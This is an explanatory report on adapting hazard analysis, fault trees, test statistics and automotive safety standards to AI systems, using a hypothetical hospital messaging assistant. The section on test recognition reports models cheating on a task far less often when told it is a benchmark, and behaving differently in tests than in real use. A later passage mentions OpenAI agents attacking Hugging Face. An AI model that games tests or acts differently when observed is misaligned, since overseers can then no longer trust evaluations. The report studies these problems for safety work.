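A hazard analysis can list 200 ways a hospital's AI assistant might harm a patient without showing which would happen once a week and which once a century. To estimate how often an accident would happen, engineers break it down into smaller events whose rates they can measure or at least guess.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted outcome to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from one event to everything it could lead to. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors was the first to use both on a large scale.

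Suppose the hospital has realised that a wrongly labelled message can wait all day, so the nurse now looks through the routine messages every hour. An urgent message could still wait until the evening in two ways (all the rates are invented):

- An urgent message waits until the evening (OR gate): 0.25%
  - The message system loses it: 0.05%
  - Both of the following happen (AND gate): 0.2%
    - The assistant labels it routine: 2%
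    - The nurse overlooks the mistake: 10%

Under an OR gate, any one of the events is enough, and small probabilities roughly add up. Under an AND gate, all the events must happen, and the probabilities multiply in a particular way:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given that *A* has happened).

The second factor is therefore how often the nurse overlooks messages that the assistant has already mislabelled. If her errors are independent of the assistant's, she overlooks 10 per cent of these messages, and together they miss 2 in every 1,000 urgent messages. If she trusts the label and overlooks half, they miss 10 in every 1,000. The assistant is equally accurate in both cases, so testing it alone could not reveal this fivefold difference.

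An event tree follows the messages forward. Suppose half of the patients whose messages are missed telephone the hospital when nobody answers. Of 10,000 urgent messages that arrive:

| What happens | Nurse overlooks 10% of mistakes | Nurse overlooks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant labels the message correctly | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| The assistant mislabels it and the nurse notices | 180 | 100 |
| The nurse overlooks it and the patient telephones | 10 | 50 |
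| The nurse overlooks it and the patient waits | 10 | 50 |

The last row may involve another dependence. A patient having a stroke is less able to phone than one with an infected finger, so the patients left waiting may be the sickest.

### When safeguards fail together

If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases and fail independently, all three miss only 1 case in 1,000. If they always miss the same cases, they miss 1 in 10, and the second and third add no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about techniques for keeping advanced AI safe, and recommends research into techniques that fail in different ways from the others.

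Most real safeguards lie between these extremes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard engineering method that splits each component's failures into those with a shared cause and those that are independent. If a tenth of the failures in the example have a shared cause, that cause alone makes all three safeguards fail together in 1 per cent of cases. Including independent failures, all three fail in about 1.1 per cent of cases, roughly ten times the estimate for independent safeguards.

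The assistant and the nurse can also fail together without influencing each other. Suppose a tenth of urgent messages are badly written. The assistant mislabels 11 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the others, while the nurse overlooks 55 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. The averages are still 2 and 10 per cent, but together they miss

0.1 × 0.11 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0065,

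or 0.65 per cent, more than three times the figure from multiplying the averages.

Shared errors make a loss more likely when it requires every error (an AND gate) and less likely when any one error is enough (an OR gate). *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If either error causes a loss, losses occur 36 per cent of the time when the errors are independent and 20 per cent when they always coincide. If a loss requires both errors, as it does when safeguards back each other up, coincidence raises the rate from 4 to 20 per cent.

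### Agents built on the same model

Companies often use one AI agent to check another, and both may run on the same model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 6,000 tasks through two copies of a small Mistral model, with the first copy passing its work to the second. The first failed on 39.4 per cent of the tasks and the second on 37.2 per cent. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 per cent of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3 per cent. Of the tasks on which at least one copy failed, both failed on 90 per cent.

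The first agent's mistakes may have spoiled the second agent's input, but failures also coincided in two other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work. Replacing one copy with another company's model reduced the association between failures, although the pair still failed together on 33 per cent of tasks, compared with the 14 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Whether two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference. The paper is a preprint. Its main experiment used a model that failed often, so stronger models may behave differently.

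Beaumaster and Schrater's results suggest that using a better model doesn't stop its copies from being wrong together. Three copies of a model each tried to work out a teammate's hidden characteristics from its behaviour. A copy was wrong 32 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong 16 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with the 3.4 and 0.15 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time with GPT-5.4-mini and about four-fifths of the time with Claude Opus 5.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more of their errors.

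Using many different models also has limits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3 per cent, so testing safeguards in pairs can underestimate how often they all fail. However, 17 is a small number of cases, and a problem with a wrong official answer would also look like a shared failure.

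Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read hazard warnings from web pages about chemicals and took a majority vote. On the substances with several warnings, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69, and the worst made 30 in 70. The vote made one mistake, so it protected against the worst model's mistakes but did no better than the best model alone. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and they estimate that a 5 per cent failure rate would remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

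The simple program that flags mentions of chest pain may therefore be more useful to the hospital than a second copy of the assistant. It would make more mistakes overall, but they would be different from the assistant's.

### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital wants to show that the assistant and the nurse together miss fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000. It tests them on *n* urgent messages and they miss none. If their true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital can reject any rate that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest rate it can't reject satisfies

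(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be 3 per cent after 100 cases without a miss. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. These cases have to be urgent messages like the ones the hospital will receive. If one message in 20 is urgent, the hospital has to collect about 60,000 messages to find 3,000 urgent ones.

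A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. The hospital could decide in advance to tolerate one miss, but it would then need about 4,700 cases.

Testing the improved assistant and the nurse separately, then multiplying their error limits, may not reduce the number of messages the hospital needs. If the assistant labelled 300 urgent messages without a mistake, that would show that it mislabels less than 1 per cent of them. If the nurse caught all of 30 mistakes, that would show that she overlooks less than 10 per cent, and multiplying the two limits gives 0.1 per cent. But the 30 mistakes must be ones the assistant really made, and if it mislabels 1 per cent of urgent messages, the hospital needs about 3,000 of them to find 30 mistakes. It could plant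 wrong labels on ordinary messages instead, but those would be easier to spot than wrong labels on the badly written messages that both the assistant and the nurse get wrong.

Repeating a test doesn't make the cases independent either. Tunctürk and colleagues' best model had 70 clean runs, ten on each of seven substances. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 4 per cent for 70 independent cases, while the exact formula gives 35 per cent for seven. When the researchers reanalysed all their results by substance instead of by run, the upper end of their estimate for this model rose from 3.6 to 33.5 per cent.

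### What an average leaves out

If one message in 20 is urgent, an assistant that labels every message routine will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every emergency. Even a miss rate calculated only for urgent messages can hide a higher miss rate for one group of patients. If 1 per cent of urgent messages are in Polish, a test that finds no misses in 3,000 urgent messages will include only about 30 in Polish. Finding no misses in 30 messages is consistent with missing up to 10 per cent of Polish speakers' emergencies.

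Rare, severe failures are especially easy to miss. Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a failure by its average severity, but they warn that most failures by AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 of an assistant's next 1,000 failures will each waste a minute and one will kill somebody. A reviewer who examines 100 of them at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fatal one and concluding that each failure wastes only a minute.

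Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, such as corrupted data or broken tools. The hospital could test 500 urgent Polish messages instead of 30. It would then have to weight the results by how common such messages are, because a deliberately difficult test doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

Counting failures without counting opportunities to fail is also misleading. Pan and colleagues analyse California's records of self-driving tests from December 2017 to November 2019. In those records, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's rate was lower, at 0.083 times per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox.

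### When a model recognises the test

A test result may not carry over to real use if the inputs or the system change. The hospital might test its assistant in June and launch it in flu season, or the supplier might update the model. Pan and colleagues consider evidence valid only for the tested configuration, so a new model, prompt or tool requires retesting whatever it affects. AI testing has the further problem that a model may detect a test and behave differently.

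*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use when asked. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. These results don't show that models think about the difference unprompted or act on it.

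One small experiment suggests that a model can look better than it is when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. These figures come from one task, and peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

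OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning included mentions of being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

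The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. The real sessions matched the test only approximately, so some of the gap may have other causes.

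Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that recognition had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites about 9 per cent for Opus 4.7, but that figure counts cases where the model stated its suspicion, so the two measures aren't comparable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

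Other evidence on the effect is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which open-weight models' remarks that they were being tested had limited effect on their behaviour, and another in which such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

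The rule of three can't correct for any of this, because it assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. The hospital could reduce the problem by running the assistant silently on live messages while staff label them as before. Bookings are harder to test this way because the hospital would have to simulate them. OpenAI found that a model can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

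### Estimating what nobody can count

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to test thousands of times. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates their likelihood by combining the probabilities of the events that would lead to an accident, as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study did.

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues published a version for AI systems, whose possible failures are too varied to list in full. As Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, describe it, an assessor examines four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. For the hospital's assistant, these include fluent writing, knowledge of medicines, the ability to book appointments, and patients' health. The assessor considers how both competence and incompetence could cause harm, then traces paths forward from each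 aspect and backward from each harm. For each path, the assessor records a range of risk and the assumptions behind it, instead of a single probability.

Jackson and colleagues compare two other approaches, each developed by some members of their team. In scenario-based estimation, analysts describe one route to harm, such as a type of cyberattack. They estimate how often people would attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. Past incidents give a baseline, and experts judge how a model's benchmark scores should change each number. A computer then repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for the expected yearly damage.

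This makes it easy to see which step limits an attacker. But analysts can cover only some of the possible routes, so the total is likely to be too low. Most current risk models also treat their estimates as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

A Bayesian network represents such dependence as a diagram of events, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. The earlier calculation about badly written messages can be drawn as a small Bayesian network, which can also be used to infer the likely cause of a miss. If the hospital learns that the assistant and the nurse both missed a message, the chance that it was badly written is 0.605/0.65, or 93 per cent. Helping patients to write clearer messages might therefore prevent more misses than adding another check.

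One drawback is that a network can require many probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no influences needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't include loops, such as attackers and defenders changing tactics in response to each other. Jackson and colleagues expect analysts to need several kinds of model, because deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit is a different task from choosing between safeguards. When two models give different results, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most.

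Both approaches rely on expert estimates where data are lacking, and few people know both AI and the field in question. Even good forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do in the laboratory trial with beginners. Some researchers ask language models to answer as if they were experts, which is cheap but relies on AI systems to estimate their own kind of risk.

### Whether rough numbers help

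Suppose the hospital's experts think that the assistant mislabels between 1 and 4 per cent of urgent messages and that the nurse overlooks between 5 and 50 per cent of those mistakes. The combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 2 per cent. That fortyfold range is too wide to justify promising patients that the system is safe. But the experts' estimates do show that the nurse's performance is the larger uncertainty, so the hospital should test that first. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that the same safeguard can reduce damage most in two models, even when the models give very different figures for total damage.

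People may repeat the number and forget the guesses behind it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such poor data, since added detail can give a false sense of accuracy. AI risk models also have no record of catastrophes to check against. NASA's managers badly underestimated the danger even though they had a record of failed rockets.

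Rough numbers are therefore better for deciding what to test or improve than for declaring a system safe. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. The hospital already has one such guarantee. Its assistant has no access to the function that cancels appointments, so nobody has to estimate how often it would cancel the wrong one.

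## Which safety-engineering methods transfer to machine learning, and do they help?

Safety engineers developed most of their methods for machines whose designers could say exactly what each part should do. The methods assume that engineers can specify correct behaviour, know the conditions in which the system will run, and study its parts separately. They also assume that the system stays the same after testing and that records of past failures exist. Machine learning weakens all these assumptions, although engineers can partly restore some of them.

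### Testing the assumptions

Testers can check an ordinary component against its written specification, but a machine-learning component has training examples instead. The National Academies committee points out that nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so designers have to assume that the model will respond sensibly to cases that fall between the examples. One system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear. Such a system can label its examples correctly and still mislabel a dog in the snow.

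Engineers can still write precise rules for the system around the model. Nobody knows how to specify what a car looks like in every possible image, but a minimum distance from obstacles is easy to state and test. Similarly, "urgent" is hard to define, but the hospital can require that no appointment take effect before the nurse approves the reply. For the model itself, the committee recommends specifying the training data, including how much is needed and which features must vary. The hospital could require examples that mention the symptom early, late, in Polish and in slang.

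A general-purpose model, unlike a lift, has no fixed setting that its designers can know in advance. FMEA starts from a list of functions, and *ARGOS* (2026) argues that no such list exists for a robot that follows open-ended instructions, because each new instruction can create a task with new dangers. *ARGOS* promotes a replacement method, so its criticism may not be impartial, but the practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about language models and image generators. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by setting limits on its own use of a general model, even though the developer can't list every use.

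A neural network is hard to study part by part because it has no clear internal parts. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that, in larger models, the boundaries between functions "are not there anymore". The components around the model also affect one another. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. STPA suits such interactions better than FMEA, but it usually has to treat the model as a single component.

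A system's error rate can also change when the mix of cases changes, even if nobody has touched the system. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a model that reads medical scans is wrong about 1 per cent of common cases and 20 per cent of rare ones. At a university hospital where 2 per cent of cases are of the rare kind, its error rate is about 1.4 per cent. At a veterans' hospital where 30 per cent are, its error rate is 6.7 per cent.

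Finally, engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the records of thousands of similar valves, but a new machine-learning model has no such record, and its predecessor's may not apply. Radiotherapy departments have begun to pool what they know about failures. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a database that combines failure modes from many FMEA studies and lets staff add their own. Users in several countries rated it well, but its makers do not yet know whether it improves risk analysis.

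### What survives

Most of the methods still work in part:

| Method | What transfers unchanged | What needs adapting | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Imagining the failure and writing down reasons for it | Including people who know the data and the users | Showing that the list is complete |
| FMEA | Listing failures in steps such as collecting data or booking | Adding failures of memory, permissions and tools | Dividing a neural network into functions |
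| STPA | Tracing losses, commands and feedback | Finding causes by experiment when a neural network gives the commands | Setting a boundary for a model with unlimited uses |
| Fault tree | Combining events with AND and OR gates | Measuring how often failures coincide | Multiplying the failure rates of similar models as if they were independent |
| Stress testing | Testing under harsher conditions than usual | Using reworded messages, corrupted data and broken tools | Reading the result as a failure rate for ordinary use |
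| Formal proof | Checking simple rules, such as the order of two actions | Putting the rules in software outside the model | Proving that a large model recognises what it sees |
| Operating envelope | Stating the permitted users, inputs and conditions | Adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs | Guaranteeing that the detector notices everything new |
| Change control | Recording changes and retesting | Treating new prompts, data and tools as changes | Predicting what a retrained model will do differently |
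| Incident reporting | Recording, explaining and correcting failures | Recording the model version and how much people used it | Assuming that retraining has removed the cause |

Many of these adaptations come from Pan and colleagues or the National Academies committee, who recommend them mainly on engineering grounds. They have much less evidence of how many failures the adapted methods prevent.

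### Envelopes, changes and incidents

The hospital might limit its assistant to adult patients, messages of up to 500 words in English or Polish, one version of the model, and a nurse who approves at most 40 replies an hour. A message in Ukrainian would go straight to the nurse. A simple program can recognise the language, but other departures from the envelope are harder to detect.

The committee explains that a neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If every message in the training data came from a patient, the assistant may not detect when one comes from a worried neighbour instead. The hospital could hold back several unusual kinds of message from training and count how many the detector flags. But the result would apply to future unusual messages only if they resembled the ones held back, which the committee says nobody can check before release.

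Change control means recording every change to a system, including its prompts and tools, and retesting whatever the change could affect. A new booking program probably affects only bookings, but a retrained model could behave differently anywhere. If the hospital needs 3,000 urgent messages to test one version and the supplier updates the model every month, the hospital needs 36,000 a year. It could reuse the same 3,000 if the supplier never sees them and so can't tune the model to them. It could also accept fewer updates, which would reduce testing but might delay fixes for known faults.

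Engineers have long used failure reporting, analysis and corrective action systems. Staff record each failure, look for its cause, make a correction and check whether the failure becomes rarer. For a machine-learning model, the correction may be retraining it or narrowing its permissions instead of replacing a part. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the version and the amount of use with each failure, so that staff can calculate a failure rate.

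Suppose the hospital finds that 12 of 4,000 urgent messages waited too long. It changes the assistant and finds 6 delays among the next 4,000. The rate has halved, but this is weak evidence that the change worked. If the change had no effect and each of the 18 delays was independently as likely to fall in one period as the other, 6 or fewer would fall in the second period about 12 per cent of the time. The hospital should keep counting delays before it declares the problem solved.

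It will also miss failures that nobody reports. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that they had no rigorous way to find social and ethical harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. A drop in reports may mean the assistant has improved or that patients have stopped complaining, so the hospital should also check a random sample of messages.

### Automated driving

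Automated driving is a useful test because it combines machine learning with established safety standards. Under one such standard, ISO 26262, engineers consider how a malfunction could cause a dangerous event, then rate how badly the event could hurt people (severity), how often the car is in that situation (exposure), and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). A table converts these ratings into a safety class from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. The lowest result, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough.

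The table doesn't multiply ranks as FMEA does, but it still depends on judgements that can be optimistic or pessimistic. In a common situation where people could die, the class is D if few drivers could avoid the harm, C if most could, and B if nearly all could. An engineer who overestimates drivers' ability to avoid harm therefore lowers the requirements for the car. The rating also needs rethinking for a driverless car, because nobody is ready to take the wheel.

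ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a separate standard covers cars that cause harm while working as designed. UL 4600, a broader standard for autonomous products, calls for safety cases, which the National Academies committee describes as covering design decisions, risk assessments and tests. Each safety claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. This makes it harder to present test results alone as proof, but a well-organised safety case can still rest on a false assumption, such as that the car will always recognise fog.

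The committee gives the example of a car designed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and good weather. The car needs a detector to recognise when it has left these conditions. Suppose it spends 200 of its 10,000 hours on the road outside them, and the detector catches 95 per cent of those hours but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. The car will drive itself for 10 hours in conditions it wasn't designed for, and fail to drive itself for 490 hours when it could have done so safely. The developer can reduce the 10 hours by making the detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms and customers will complain.

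A developer's release criteria should also reflect where errors occur. The committee recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as joining an expressway or turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting stricter targets where mistakes would be more harmful. Suppose a car handles 99.9 per cent of a million expressway merges correctly and 98 per cent of 10,000 turns across a crossing. Its overall success rate is 99.88 per cent, so it would meet a single target of 99.8 per cent even though it makes a mistake on one in 50 turns where people may be walking. A separate team should collect the test data.

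Records from public roads can show whether cars improve after testing begins. Pan and colleagues checked this with the Californian records, which count exits from autonomous mode, not crashes. For each company, they modelled the expected number of exits in month *t* as

exits = miles × e^(*α* + *βt*),

where *α* sets the initial rate and *β* describes how it changes each month.

For Waymo, *β* was −0.021, or about 2 per cent fewer exits per mile each month, which would be a fall of 40 per cent over two years. If the exits were independent, the standard error was 0.011, which would make the improvement borderline significant. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, perhaps because one software fault or a week of bad weather caused several exits. So Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it to 0.016. The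 resulting 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 5 per cent a month to a rise of 1 per cent.

Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after this correction, while Zoox's rate stayed flat. A falling rate doesn't prove that a car has become safer, because a company can also reduce exits by choosing easier roads or telling its test drivers to intervene less. These records are about seven years old, so they are more useful as an example of how to measure progress than as a description of today's driverless cars.

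### Whether the methods find more failures

The experiment that Klein cites to support premortems tested how well people could name reasons for an outcome, not whether fewer projects failed. Most of the evidence on machine learning has the same limitation.

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022 about their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes and then discussed it for ten. The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They valued FMEA's ordered steps and liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose.

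Participants were less sure that their employers would use either method. Employers rewarded product teams for launches, ethics reviews were sometimes optional, and the people who found a problem often lacked the power to fix it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". STPA seemed to need more training and cooperation between teams, and participants wanted concrete evidence of its results before trying it.

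This shows that the methods appeal to people who already assess ethical risks for a living, but none of the 30 was an expert in safety engineering or had time to carry out a full analysis. In an earlier study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

The text-to-image study by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, put both methods to use. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated image generators. They then applied each method to three stages of such a product:

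| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe commands from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Although the totals were equal, the methods found some different problems. FMEA showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words, or words that particular social groups use, which would make the generator work badly for those groups. STPA found this too, but it also found problems between teams. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late, and the product team might never see what the output filter was blocking. FMEA could have covered these problems if the analysts had listed communication between teams as a function, but nothing in the method prompted them to.

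Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the workshops and interviews. That is little time for a product with millions of users. But she led all six, so what she learned from one method could have helped her with the other. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published discussions of image generators, which shows that some of the problems they identified may be new, but not that those problems will occur.

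Another way to judge a method is by whether two teams that use it get the same results. The National Academies committee recommends having several teams write safety requirements independently and treats close agreement as a good sign. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of car hazards, and two engineers agreed on about 90 per cent of its entries. However, they were reviewing analyses that other engineers had already written. Two teams writing their own analyses would probably agree less, and teams with the same training could agree because they had overlooked the same things.

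The evidence from real accidents is historical. Rismani and colleagues credit safety engineering with significantly reducing accidents and failures in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. But they also say that the medical-device and car industries adopted it alongside changes in regulation and in how companies worked. This history is therefore much better evidence for safety engineering as a whole than for FMEA or STPA in particular.

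A direct trial of whether hazard analysis prevents incidents would have to be large. If 10 per cent of AI products caused a serious incident in their first year and a good hazard analysis halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 products with the analysis and 430 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This helps to explain why researchers count hazards instead, but the number of hazards found doesn't measure how much safer a product becomes.

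### Hazard analysis by language models

Language models can remove much of the labour of hazard analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups and 145 losses these groups could suffer. The model then listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and merged them into 50 under human supervision.

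The researchers say they would not have thought of some of the hazards themselves, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. But when designing safeguards, they chose three others as illustrations: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way to withdraw consent. A real team with little time could make the same choice for worse reasons. The model also mixed dangers with missing features. The lack of a dashboard, for example, is a reason a danger might go unnoticed. Easily generated lists therefore shift much of the work from thinking of hazards to deciding which ones matter.

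Models do well at listing possible failures when the answers are already in a document. *From Documents to Database* (2025) tested whether a small language model could list the places where 12 types of industrial equipment might fail. When the model had the whole reference guide for each type, 99 per cent of its answers matched entries in experts' failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs), and it found 84 per cent of the experts' entries. It did much worse without a guide. A new AI product rarely has a guide to its own failures, so the results with a guide are weak evidence of how well a model would identify that product's failures.

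Rating hazards is harder than listing them. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 analyses from car-industry projects, all about cars accelerating or applying torque when they shouldn't. They gave nine language models 1,000 scenarios from these analyses, including details such as the road, weather, speeds and nearby people, and asked the models to describe the danger in each and rate it under ISO 26262.

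On a scale from 0 to 1, no model scored above 0.20 for explaining how the scenario would lead to harm, but most scored above 0.9 for naming who could get hurt. The paper's abstract says that models often produce plausible hazard narratives, but these scores suggest that such narratives can still get the causes wrong.

For the safety class, the best model scored 0.261 on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. The models had particular trouble judging whether people could avoid the harm. They also made a dangerous mistake, rating 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had placed in classes A to C as needing no safety class. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0 per cent.

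Accuracy alone can hide this. When the models wrote out their reasoning, one model's accuracy rose from 24 to 53 per cent, but the nine models together dismissed far more of the serious cases. Many of the scenarios need no safety class, so a model can gain accuracy by giving that answer more often. The test covers one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better, but a team that let these models rate its hazards would have got an overoptimistic analysis.

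Training a model on experts' examples may help. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) reports that, on the related task of assessing security risks, a general-purpose model got 47 per cent of cases right in under a minute and did worse than the human experts. It also reports that a model with extra training on a small set of examples beat six of the seven experts. This is encouraging for routine cases, but such a model could also learn the experts' habitual mistakes.

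The choice of model also affects how much an analysis finds. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had models from five companies apply STPA to an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe commands per system and GPT-4o listed 45. Repeating the analysis with the same model usually gave a similar number, so a team that used only one model could wrongly conclude that its list was complete. Claude's longer lists aren't necessarily better, since they may contain more trivial or repeated entries.

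Even measuring agreement between models is difficult. The researchers' software at first reported total disagreement because the models used different labels for the same things. Matching by wording found some agreement, and matching by sentence meaning raised the match rate by another 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Human teams would pose the same problem, because one team might write "the nurse skims the drafts" and another "the reviewer approves replies unread" to describe the same finding.

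Tetteh and colleagues also built safeguards against common errors. For each of the four ways a command can go wrong, their software requires the model to fill in an entry or explain why that category doesn't apply. It also checks for vague requirements and for safety standards the model may have invented. It records which model and instructions produced each analysis, so that later changes don't go unnoticed. In 20 tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, 21 written principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

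These checks cover only what the model has written, so if it never mentions the family's shared mailbox, the software has no entry to check. The danger is greater when the analyst and the product use similar models, because similar models tend to share errors. The trail assistant ran inside ChatGPT, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, analysed it. If both wrongly assumed that the trail information was always current, the assistant would send people to closed trails and the analysis would not list this as a hazard. A model from another company might notice the mistake, but someone who maintains the trails is more likely to.

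Researchers can use past incidents to test for such blind spots. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four language models the reports of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked for the root causes. This is easier than prediction, because a report already describes what went wrong. In a harder test, researchers would give a model only a description of the clinic before the incident, then check whether the actual cause was among the first ten hazards it listed. They would have to use incidents the model could not have read about during training.

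## How can the analysis be organised so that a bad finding stops a release?

A company can learn of a serious hazard and still carry on. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to get the models out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. The employees said the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesman said it took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Apparently, no rule required the executives to act on the warning.

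### From before training to after release

A developer can create such a rule by dividing the work into stages and requiring a written result before each new stage begins. The company policies that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. If a supplier trained a new version of the hospital's assistant, the full sequence might look like this:

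| Stage | Analysis | Author | Independent reviewer | Written output | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Premortem, hazards and likely misuse | Supplier's product team, with a nurse and a receptionist | A safety engineer from another department | Hazard list and release limits | Every hazard has an owner, a test and a limit |
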